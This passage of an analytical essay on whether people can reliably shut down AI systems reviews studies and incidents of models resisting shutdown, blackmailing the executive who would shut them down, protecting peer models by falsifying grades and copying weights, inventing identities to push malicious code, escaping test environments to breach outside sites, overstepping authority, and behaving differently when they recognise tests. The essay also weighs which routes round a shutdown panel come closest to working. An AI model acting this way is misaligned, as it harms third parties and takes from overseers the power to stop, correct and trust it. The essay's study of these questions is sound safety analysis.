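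A participant in a one-week research sprint run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, tested both sides of the dispute on OpenAI's o4-mini. Under one of Palisade's original prompts, the model resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs. Palisade had reported 23.4 per cent for the same model and prompt, a difference that the small sample could explain. With instructions modelled on DeepMind's, the model resisted in none of another 100 runs. A model that resisted 3 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of showing no resistance in 100 runs, and the participant notes that resistance might return in other settings.

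The two sides disagree less about why models resisted shutdown than the headlines suggested, since the title of Palisade's paper attributes the resistance to incomplete tasks. According to Live Science, Palisade's researchers mentioned survival behaviour and ambiguous instructions as possible causes but thought these "can't be the whole explanation".

DeepMind's explanation is a convincing reply to talk of a survival drive, but it doesn't help the officials much. The prompt that o4-mini resisted 15 per cent of the time had asked it to allow itself to be shut down, "even if you have not completed the task". Most people would think that clear enough. An official who needs to stop a system in an emergency will probably write something similar, in a hurry, to a system that already has pages of instructions from other people, whereas a breaker would work however badly she worded her order. *The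 Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of such cases, rightly concludes that instructions alone do not secure compliance with a stop command. It also gives figures for blackmail, which are discussed below.

Thorstad gives three more reasons not to read much into Palisade's results. The models were not doing anything harmful, so the trials don't show what they would do if continuing would cause a catastrophe. The results come from one study of one task. And he thinks the problem lies largely with Grok 4, one of thirteen models, which researchers already considered unusually risky. The first two are good reasons for caution about predicting a catastrophe, which is his subject. The third is weaker. It fits the trials that put the instruction to allow shutdown in the user's message, but o4-mini's 23.4 per cent came from trials that put it in the system prompt, and o3 and GPT-5 also resisted most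 of the time when they weren't given the instruction.

### Newer models and signed orders

In October 2026, *ShutdownMod* reported 63,000 tests on seven newer models. Each test inserted an order to stop into a recorded run, and a model had to respond as if the work were its own. The runs came from SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix software bugs; Terminal-Bench 2, where they carry out tasks at a command line; and SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations with coding agents. The order took six forms, including a plain stop request and a warning that the budget was nearly spent.

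An agent that reads "stop now" may not know whether the order comes from its operator or from a stranger trying to disrupt its work. This experiment addressed that ambiguity, which Palisade's had not, by letting the agent check whether a trusted operator had signed the order. The agent could also stop, postpone the shutdown or refuse.

With the signature check available, agents failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed no more than 0.3 per cent of the time in any setting. The researchers also ran the two benchmarks without the check. In a separate test, they hid false orders in data that agents read while working, and the agents were supposed to carry on. The results on Terminal-Bench differ widely.

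| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without check | Stopped for a hidden false order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

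Fable 5 almost never stopped for a false order, but when it had no way to check orders, it also ignored nearly a quarter of the real ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a real order, but anyone who could insert a sentence into its files could usually stop it. A system that stops for anyone gives a saboteur as much control as it gives the officials, so some of this "resistance" is desirable. The signature check separates it fairly well from resistance to real orders.

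It doesn't remove all of the resistance. On SWE-chat, 60.8 per cent of the failures to stop came after the agent had checked the signature and learned that the order was genuine. These failures made up a little under 1 per cent of all responses. Some of them are probably clerical errors. In 18.5 per cent of the SWE-chat failures that the researchers classified by reason, the agent agreed to stop and asked for no delay, but chose "postpone".

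Other agents cited their unfinished work. In 14.4 per cent of the failures on SWE-bench, the agent said that it was nearly done, and in about a quarter of those on SWE-chat, it said that the task came first. Kimi K3 treated the budget warning as a deadline, writing that it had to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". A separate AI model sorted these explanations, and an agent's explanation may not be the cause of what it did. But the explanations fit Palisade's finding that unfinished work accounts for much of the problem. They also fit the timing on SWE-bench, where DeepSeek V4 Pro ignored 1.6 per cent of orders at the start of a run and 6.1 per cent at the end. On Terminal-Bench, however, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6 per cent to 2.9 per cent, mainly because it became less suspicious of the orders.

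Qwen ignored 6.1 per cent of all orders on SWE-chat but 18.2 per cent of the plain requests to stop, a difference that the average hides. Notices that the task had been cancelled met the least resistance in all three settings. If officials had tested Qwen only with those notices, they would have thought it far more reliable than it was.

The low rates for the best models are encouraging, but they come from an easier test than Palisade's. *ShutdownMod* measures how an agent responds to an order to stop, and the agent has no shutdown mechanism to tamper with. So the fall from Grok 4's 97 per cent to Grok 4.6's 0.4 per cent does not show that xAI fixed the problem. Each trial also includes only one order, and an agent that ignored it might have obeyed a second. Most importantly, as the researchers point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never giving the order would get a perfect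 score.

### Pressure on the person who decides

Developers publish their own test results for new models in documents called system cards. The Claude 4 card, released in 2025, drew attention for one test. According to Thorstad, Anthropic gave the model access to fictional emails implying that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at five o'clock. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown, but it did not tamper with the switch itself.

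Anthropic then ran similar scenarios on models from several developers. *The Law of Stop* reports that leading models blackmailed the executive responsible for the shutdown in 79 to 96 per cent of runs. In a deliberately extreme version, most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert that would have saved his life. These rates are too high to treat as flukes, but they don't show how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use, because the researchers built the scenarios to leave few other ways of avoiding the shutdown.

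Google DeepMind found in March 2026 that such behaviour depended largely on prompts that stressed how important it was for the model to achieve its goal. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that without such language the risk of scheming for self-preservation fell to almost nothing, and that businesses' real prompts almost never contain it. One of Anthropic's variations is harder to explain this way, because most models still resorted to blackmail when they had no assigned goal and the replacement had the same priorities. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of this came from a desire to survive, from poor reasoning about the company's interests, or from suspicion of the set-up.

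These results are the best available evidence for something like a wish to survive, but they are ambiguous. They are clearer evidence about the officials' position, because if a model will sometimes threaten the person who can shut it down, whatever its reason, her freedom to do so depends partly on the model's restraint.

More capable models aren't always less restrained. The most capable models Palisade tested resisted shutdown the most, but Anthropic reports that its Sonnet 5 is less well aligned than more capable models in its Opus and Mythos classes. In the same assessment, Sonnet 5 showed less risky behaviour on its own initiative than Sonnet 4.6. These general measures are relevant to shutdown because a model has to take some initiative to interfere with a switch. But one score can combine many kinds of conduct, and a model could improve on most of them without becoming more willing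 to stop.

### Models that protect other models

The officials might hope to have one AI system watch another, but the watcher would have to report honestly even if its report led to a shutdown. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested this in 2026 with seven models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Kahn describes the test scenarios as set in a fictional company called OpenBrain. A model had to grade another model's work or manage the server that held the other model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If it did the job faithfully, people would shut the other model down, and nobody had asked it to prevent that.

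All seven models sometimes protected a peer, which the researchers call "peer preservation". They inflated its marks, disabled its shutdown mechanism, or copied its weights to another server. Some broke the rules only when they thought nobody was watching. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when its records described a good working relationship with the other model. Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97 per cent of trials. The behaviour was weaker, but still present, when a model had a bad history with its peer.

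These are the highest rates in particular conditions and don't describe how the models behave in general. They would still be alarming if they held in the arrangement described earlier, in which any one of five systems can cut the power to them all. If each system protected the others as often as Gemini 3 Flash did at its highest rate, all five would refuse to cut the power about 98.5 per cent of the time.

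Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused openly. It called shutting down its peer "unethical", said that the peer deserved an appeal, and sometimes tried to dissuade the user. Open refusal is still resistance, but people know about it and can shut the peer down themselves. Even Gemini 3 Flash acknowledged this after moving a peer's weights. Toback, in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, quotes its reply to the researchers that if they chose to destroy the other model, "you will have to do it yourselves". Someone with access to both servers could have done so. A model that secretly falsified the marks would be more dangerous, because nobody would know they needed to intervene.

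Critics cited in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) think the results may reflect the experiment's structure more than any cooperation between models, which may have recognised that they were in a simulation. According to Kahn, the researchers repeated the weight-copying scenarios using software that many companies use to run agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently made copies. This only partly answers the critics, because the tools were realistic but the company and its records were still invented. The records also gave each model a history with its peer, and a model that has learned from human stories about loyalty may just be following the pattern of those stories.

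The researchers don't claim to know the motive. One of them, Yujin Potter, told critics that "we never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation". The team has suggested that the cause could be role-playing, patterns learned from human writing or, as quoted in Fortune (2026), "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". It would be useful to compare how a model treats an AI peer with how it treats a human employee who will be fired after a bad review. If it protects both equally, loyalty among machines is a poor explanation, and developers may have taught the model to avoid harm a little too broadly.

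Excessive kindness would be no less of a problem for the officials than loyalty. Clark predicted that a kind system might work around a switch to help the people it serves. Here models may have done so to help another machine, though no one had taught them to value machines. The result is also evidence against assuming that a model willing to accept one shutdown will accept another. In *ShutdownMod*, Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always accepted an order to stop its own work, yet the same model often copied a peer's weights to save them from deletion. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1 per cent of trials when alone and in 31 per cent when it had information about a peer.

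### The model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, after internal tests, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". It also didn't adequately tell users what work it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission and used external tools when this was unsafe.

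None of these reports describes the model resisting shutdown. The tests are still relevant because an order to stop withdraws the model's authority to do anything further. If a model often exceeds its authority in ordinary work, people have some reason to doubt that it would obey that order. The model's inaccurate accounts of its work are a separate problem. If the officials' system misdescribes what it has done, they may not turn their keys when they should, even if it would stop as soon as they did.

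OpenAI had been trying to fix what Jain calls "model laziness", which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* describes as a tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. The article says that the model had improved on this. Customers want an agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle. But a shutdown notice in the middle of a maths test is also an obstacle, and training a model to overcome difficulties in its tasks could plausibly make it more inclined to overcome shutdown notices too. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that anything regarding safety and alignment involves a trade-off. Developers might avoid this one by training models to treat an order to stop differently from other obstacles, and the best scores in *ShutdownMod* suggest that they can, at least when the order is clear.

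OpenAI's staff exercised control over the model when they found the behaviour, judged it unacceptable and kept the model from the public. That is some evidence against the idea that developers have already lost control of such models, although the company did not need the model's cooperation to withhold it and was not trying to stop it against resistance.

### What would settle the question

More trials in the same setting would not tell the officials much more about how dependable a system's willingness is, because the uncertainty comes mostly from differences between settings. To be 95 per cent confident that a system ignores fewer than one order in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. Fable 5 had no recorded failures in 3,000 orders on SWE-chat, although these came from only 50 conversations and so were not fully independent. But it ignored 23 per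 cent of orders on Terminal-Bench when it couldn't check who had sent them.

A better experiment would put the shutdown control within the model's reach, give it a clear and genuine order to stop, and include chances to prevent that order from being given. The researchers would then vary the wording, the placement, the amount of unfinished work and how much would be lost by stopping. They would also need models with aims acquired in training, because the goals in these tests come almost entirely from instructions. *ShutdownMod* warns that a model pursuing a misaligned goal of its own might resist more. If interference stayed very rare across all these conditions, the officials would have good evidence that the system would reliably permit shutdown in situations like those tested. A sharp rise in a few conditions would show them when not to rely on its permission.

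Evidence that a model wants to survive would require three conditions: the model has no task left to finish, the shutdown order is clear, and the model is convinced that a replacement would serve all its other goals just as well. If it still interfered, however researchers worded the order, a wish to survive would be the most natural explanation. DeepMind's trials met the first two conditions in separate experiments and found no resistance. Anthropic's variation came closer to the third and found a good deal of resistance, but its models did not always believe what they were told about the replacement.

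Neither experiment would show whether people could still stop a model that resisted. To find out, researchers would have to instruct or train a model to oppose shutdown, give it the access it would have in its normal work, and then try to stop it with every control they had. If Grok 4 got round the program inside its test machine but stopped when somebody cut the power, its developers would still have an enforceable control over it, even with a resistance rate of 97 per cent. If a model had never resisted in any test but could keep running after they cut the power, their control would work only while the model permitted it.

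## Whether a system can outmanoeuvre the people who hold the switch

A system disposed to avoid shutdown threatens the three officials' panel only if it can keep them from shutting it down. Experiments and incidents from 2025 and 2026 give some indication of how well current systems can manipulate, predict or preempt the people who might stop them.

### Persuading strangers

Hinton's prediction that AI will talk people out of using a switch is about future systems, but current ones are already more persuasive than expert humans, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The persuader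 was either a human or a leading AI model, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

The AI beat every group of human persuaders, including debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Most of the human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

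| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top laypeople from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still lost to it by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The gap closed only when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed.

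The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. An easy precaution would therefore be for the officials to allow the system only fifty words every minute and a half while they decide whether to stop it. They would still face something like a champion debater, but it could not overwhelm them with claims they have no time to check.

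### From a stranger to an official

The participants had little at stake and could freely change their answers. The officials, by contrast, have a duty to stop a dangerous system, know that they are dealing with an AI, and can ask one another for advice. They also know more about the subject, and the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller with better-informed participants. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Firm disagreement also offers little protection. After talking to the AI, 48 per cent of the participants who had initially opposed the proposal supported it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans.

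A shift of 13 points on a scale of agreement doesn't show how much less likely an official would be to turn her key. The fourth experiment is more relevant because it measured what people did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional fundraiser. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence. Turning a key is a yes-or-no act, though, so the closer comparison is the share of people who gave anything, which was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the fundraisers. The participants also had at most £1 at stake, far less than an official who has to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and cutting off a hospital's power.

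When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This makes a slow campaign to convince officials that shutdowns are always a mistake somewhat less worrying, although a system that talks to them every day could keep renewing the effect. The fading doesn't help in an emergency, when the system only needs officials to hesitate for a few days.

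Suppose each official would turn her key 95 per cent of the time if she never heard from the system, and 80 per cent of the time after it had argued with her. If the officials decide independently, this moderate persuasiveness would raise the panel's failure rate from 0.7 per cent of emergencies to about 10 per cent. That would be a serious loss, but the officials would still have most of their power to shut the system down.

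### A maintainer who refused

Manipulation can also involve lying about who is speaking. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, disclosed that an agent had done this during one of AISI's cyber security exercises. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

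AISI had given the agent internet access and switched off the developer's safety filters, and it can't yet say whether the agent realised that the people were real. But nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It was trying to finish a hard task, and deceiving a maintainer was one of the ways it found to do that.

A two-key rule is particularly vulnerable to a system that invents people. An official may well decide not to use her key if she is told that two specialists have looked into the matter and are satisfied, but the system might have made them up. Mitchell (2026), in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*, reports that the case led security specialists to warn against approvals that depend on one person's judgement. A second person helps only if the two can confer in a way that the system can't imitate, most simply by meeting in person.

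One refusal is weak evidence about how often such attempts would fail, since an agent that succeeded half the time would also be refused half the time. But the officials have an advantage over software maintainers. An agent with a 5 per cent chance of fooling any one maintainer has a 92 per cent chance of fooling at least one in fifty, if the attempts are independent. To keep the panel from working, it has to fool two of three particular people, and at 5 per cent each its chance of doing so is only 0.7 per cent. AISI is less reassured by its own case, saying that in several instances the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

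### Forecasting what a particular person will do

To stay just below the point at which the officials would act, a system has to predict where that point is. Researchers have studied a similar skill in "digital twins", which are language models given information about a real person and asked to answer questions as that person would.

Some of the scores for digital twins look high. Park and colleagues built twins from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that these twins scored 0.83 on a survey of social attitudes, where 1 would mean predicting people's answers as well as people repeat their own. Twins built only from demographic facts, such as age and sex, scored 0.74. The interview-based twins scored only 0.66 on economic games, where people make choices about money. A second project collected more than 500 answers per person, and its twins reached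 71.7 per cent accuracy. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), that is about 87.7 per cent of the accuracy with which people match their own earlier answers.

These figures mean less than they appear to, because much of what people say is easy to guess without knowing them. Tianyi Peng and colleagues compared twins with their human counterparts on 164 outcomes, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins with rich personal data had an accuracy of 0.748, twins with only demographic data 0.746, and random answers 0.629. A model given no information about the individual did only slightly worse than the twins with rich data, so most of the improvement over chance seems to have come from information about how people in general tend to answer. *Large Language Models as Digital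 Twins* (2026) found much the same with personality questionnaires, where models often achieved a low average error by staying close to what is typical of the population. GPT-4, by now an old model, was a partial exception. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) used a long-running American household survey and found that language models contained a lot of predictive information about some economic variables and much less about others.

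To avoid notice for weeks, a system has to make many correct forecasts in a row. Suppose it plans ten risky steps and judges correctly three times in four whether the officials would object to a step. If its errors are independent, it gets through all ten only about 6 per cent of the time. To succeed 90 per cent of the time, it would have to judge correctly 99 times in 100.

The officials shouldn't rely too heavily on this, since they may be easier to predict than people answering a questionnaire. They follow written rules, keep calendars and leave a record of every drill. A system that sees their reactions can also test them with something harmless before it tries anything serious. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* notes that training a model on people's recorded behaviour can make it better at predicting their later actions. To be harder to predict, officials could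 keep some alarm thresholds secret and change them occasionally.

### Acting before anyone knows

The panel does nothing until two officials have a reason to turn their keys. A system may therefore be able to achieve its goal without predicting or deceiving anyone, by finishing before the officials find out what it is doing.

OpenAI's models escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, looking for answers to the test they were taking. OpenAI began investigating after a security alert on 19 July and connected its agents with the attack on 20 July, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). By then Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own machines, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged the next day in its first public statement. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison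 (2026) says OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled.

OpenAI took much longer to notice another incident. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public files on an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed a public tip-off address at the responsible agency, whose staff first saw the message the following afternoon. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached personal records. Prime Minister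 Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

| Incident | Agent's first act | Discovery by the organisation running it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's exercise | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Medicare website | 18 June | by 12 August | up to 55 days |

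A perfect off-switch would have made no difference during these delays. AISI's agent had about three days to act before anyone noticed, and at most an hour afterwards, because AISI ended every test run within an hour of its alert. A panel that worked in one minute would have shortened the episode by little more than 1 per cent, while noticing a day earlier would have shortened it by about a third. In the Medicare case, the agent had probably finished long before anybody looked, so an off-switch would not have helped.

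OpenAI was partly responsible for the delay. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, one team had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know this. In much of its other work, OpenAI used monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it hadn't turned them on for these tests. OpenAI says its present monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved them with hindsight from this incident, so they ought to do well on it.

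The agents weren't especially good at predicting people either. Many already had the answer they needed but kept attacking Hugging Face because they had misjudged how OpenAI would mark the test, and the extra effort didn't raise their scores. Their activity had also caused an outage in one of OpenAI's own services in early July. They went undetected for so long because the company was looking in the wrong places. A system that was trying to hide would presumably have been harder to detect.

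By 19 July the agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An administrator can often change the software that stops programs on a cluster, so the agents had much of what preemption requires. OpenAI began stopping the test runs the same day and describes no attempt by the agents to prevent it. The agents are not known to have made any shutdown control useless, so this falls short of full preemption.

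### When people did stop the work

People could still halt training once they knew what had happened. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October. No system is known to have kept training or running despite either pause.

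The pauses are evidence that the company had not lost control. It lost money and time by pausing, and neither commercial pressure nor anything its models wrote stopped it from doing so. The pauses are weaker evidence about what would happen if a system resisted. Pausing training mostly means not starting the next job, which doesn't require a model's cooperation. The agents that OpenAI interrupted may also have had no warning, unlike the models in Palisade's experiments, which resisted after reading a notice that shutdown was coming. The officials should therefore turn their keys without announcing it first.

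It would also be hard to know if a pause had failed. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. OpenAI decided for itself when the September pause should end.

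One of OpenAI's reforms would be worth copying. Staff who receive one of its most severe alerts are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An ordinary rule lets a manipulative system keep running if it can make officials unsure whether there is any danger. Because doubt leads to a shutdown under OpenAI's rule, the system has to convince them within the half hour that there is no danger. But that is about twice as long as the median conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' policy experiments, so officials shouldn't spend the time asking the system to explain itself.

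### How close each method is to working

Suppose the officials have monitors that the system can't edit, confer in person, and use a panel that operates a breaker no software can reach. Of the three methods, preemption seems nearest to defeating even this well-run control, because agents have already broken through barriers that their developers trusted and gone unnoticed for days. The breaker would still stop the machines in the building, but not a copy of the system that had left before the alarm. Prediction seems farthest from defeating the control, given how little personal data has improved forecasts of what individuals will do. It may also be the least necessary method, since slow monitoring keeps the officials unaware just as effectively.

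Manipulation is harder to assess. The case that AI is already superhuman is strongest here, and even a breaker that no software can reach needs a person to open it. But the best evidence comes from strangers who had no reason to be on their guard, and the one maintainer whom an agent seriously tried to deceive turned it down. Nobody can yet infer from shifts in political opinion how often a trained official would be persuaded not to use her shutdown key.

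Researchers could measure this directly by giving trained officials cases in which the right decision is to stop, and instructing a system to talk them out of it. For the panel to fail less than 1 per cent of the time, the system would have to persuade each official less than about 5.9 per cent of the time. Fifty independent trials without a success would establish this with 95 per cent confidence. The useful measure of how well a system predicts officials' behaviour is how much simulated damage it can do before two of them turn their keys, and how much more it can do after reading their files.

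Whether a system can preempt a shutdown depends on how quickly each side acts. Let *V* be the time the system needs to disable the panel or get a copy of itself out of the panel's reach, *D* the time the officials need to notice, and *S* the time they then need to stop it. The panel protects them only if *D* + *S* is less than *V*. Testers could estimate *V* by instructing the system to attack a replica of the building's network, and *D* by staging incidents without telling the officials when. If the system needs 48 hours, and the officials take six to notice and one to act, they stop it with 41 hours to spare. If the next version needs only five hours, it finishes an hour before the officials notice, and reducing *S* would not help.

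## Whether people could tell a permitted control from an enforceable one

The three officials have now run twenty drills, and the system has stopped every time. The drills can show how quickly the officials notice trouble and act on it, but they are weaker evidence of why the system stops. The panel may force it to stop, or the system may be allowing the panel to work.

Suppose, for illustration, that before the drills the officials think it equally likely that their control is enforceable and that it works only with the system's permission. Suppose also that a permitting system would resist one drill in ten, at random. The chance that it would let all twenty succeed is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, whereas an enforceable control would pass them all. Twenty clean drills therefore lower the odds of "permitted" against "enforceable" from 1 to about 0.12, and the probability that the control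 is merely permitted from 50 per cent to about 11 per cent. Ten more clean drills would lower it to about 4 per cent.

Suppose instead that a permitting system can recognise drills and resists only real shutdowns. It would be certain to pass all twenty drills, just as an enforceable control would, so the probability that the control is enforceable would stay at 50 per cent, even after twenty thousand drills.

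The officials wouldn't know which sort of permitting system they might have. If they split the 50 per cent equally between the two, twenty clean drills reduce the probability of "permitted" only to about 36 per cent, and no number of drills can bring it below a third. The drills also raise the chance that the system, if the control is merely permitted, can tell a drill from an emergency, from 50 to 89 per cent.

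### Models that recognise tests

Present models can often tell when they are being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that OpenAI's o3 wrote that it was in an alignment test in 2 per cent of such tests at the start of one training run and 20.6 per cent by the end. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) explains that this run rewarded only capability, came before any safety training and contained no alignment tests. The model never wrote that it was in an alignment test when its capabilities were being tested, so it wasn't calling every test an alignment test.

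The broader term "metagaming" means reasoning about how someone outside the scenario will grade, reward or monitor the model. A model can do this without deciding whether it is being tested. In one example, o3 considered breaking an instruction, reasoned that people could inspect what it had run, and obeyed. A system that shut down when officials told it to because someone was probably watching would pass every drill they attended.

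In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models records of conversations and agents' work, and asked whether each record came from a test or from real use. For a randomly chosen test record and real record, the models rated the test record as more test-like between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, because a model that can't tell the difference when asked is unlikely to do so unasked.

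Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months. Better tests may help only for a while, since OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look plainly artificial to the next.

### What models do when they recognise a test

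Recognition spoils a drill only if it changes how the system behaves, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how often six OpenAI models respected warnings they met while working, in a safety test and in similar real situations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models wrote that they were in a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones. Yet all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

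The explanation seems to be what the models thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they guessed correctly that it concerned warnings, but 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought it tested whether they would fall for malicious instructions planted in their work. When Hsu and Arnesen told a model only that it was in a test, the results did not change significantly, but naming the right or the wrong purpose changed them a lot, in opposite directions. Six models and an approximate matching of test cases to real ones are a narrow basis for a general rule, but the finding counts against the simple fear that models behave better whenever they notice they are being tested.

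A failed drill also proves less than it seems to, because the system might ignore the officials' order if it thinks they are testing whether it falls for forged orders. The officials could announce the drill's purpose beforehand, but then they would learn only how the system behaves after they tell it what they want to see.

Another result is closer to what the officials fear. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to Fable 5.1, whose rates were 57 and 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, and the comparison comes from a single environment.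 If the result holds up, one version of a model can behave the same way in tests and outside them while its successor doesn't, so twenty drills with the first would be poor evidence about the second.

Neither experiment concerned shutdown, but the rates illustrate how much recognition could matter. Suppose that a permitting system recognises drills as often as OpenAI's models said they recognised the test, and that it resists one in ten of the drills it mistakes for real shutdowns. After twenty drills without resistance, the probability that the control is merely permitted would be 29 per cent with a recognition rate of 57.0 per cent, and 42 per cent with a rate of 83.7 per cent.

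Officials would find it hard to make drills indistinguishable from emergencies, because an emergency usually follows something that the system has done. They could stop the system without notice, in the middle of valuable work, and toss a coin afterwards to decide whether it ever runs again. Nothing in the order itself would then show whether it was a drill. But a system that has done nothing alarming could still infer that the order is probably a drill, and one that has just done something alarming could infer that it is probably real. About half of the systems stopped this way would also never run again.

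### Reasoning that is harder to read

Much of what researchers know about test recognition comes from the reasoning that present models write out before they act. If the officials' system wrote "this is only a drill" before stopping, the officials would know to discount the result. This method depends on models continuing to write such things down.

People may be unable to tell a permitted control from an enforceable one. In one test of whether o3 would falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9 per cent of runs late in its capability training to 2.7 per cent in the released model, and misconduct fell from 95.2 per cent to 0.7. Safety training may have worked, or the model may have learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are still working on how to distinguish these explanations. The same doubt applies to Apollo's later finding, reported in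 Forkast, that GPT-5.6 Sol remarked on alignment tests in 16 per cent of samples, down from 43 per cent for an earlier version of GPT-5.5.
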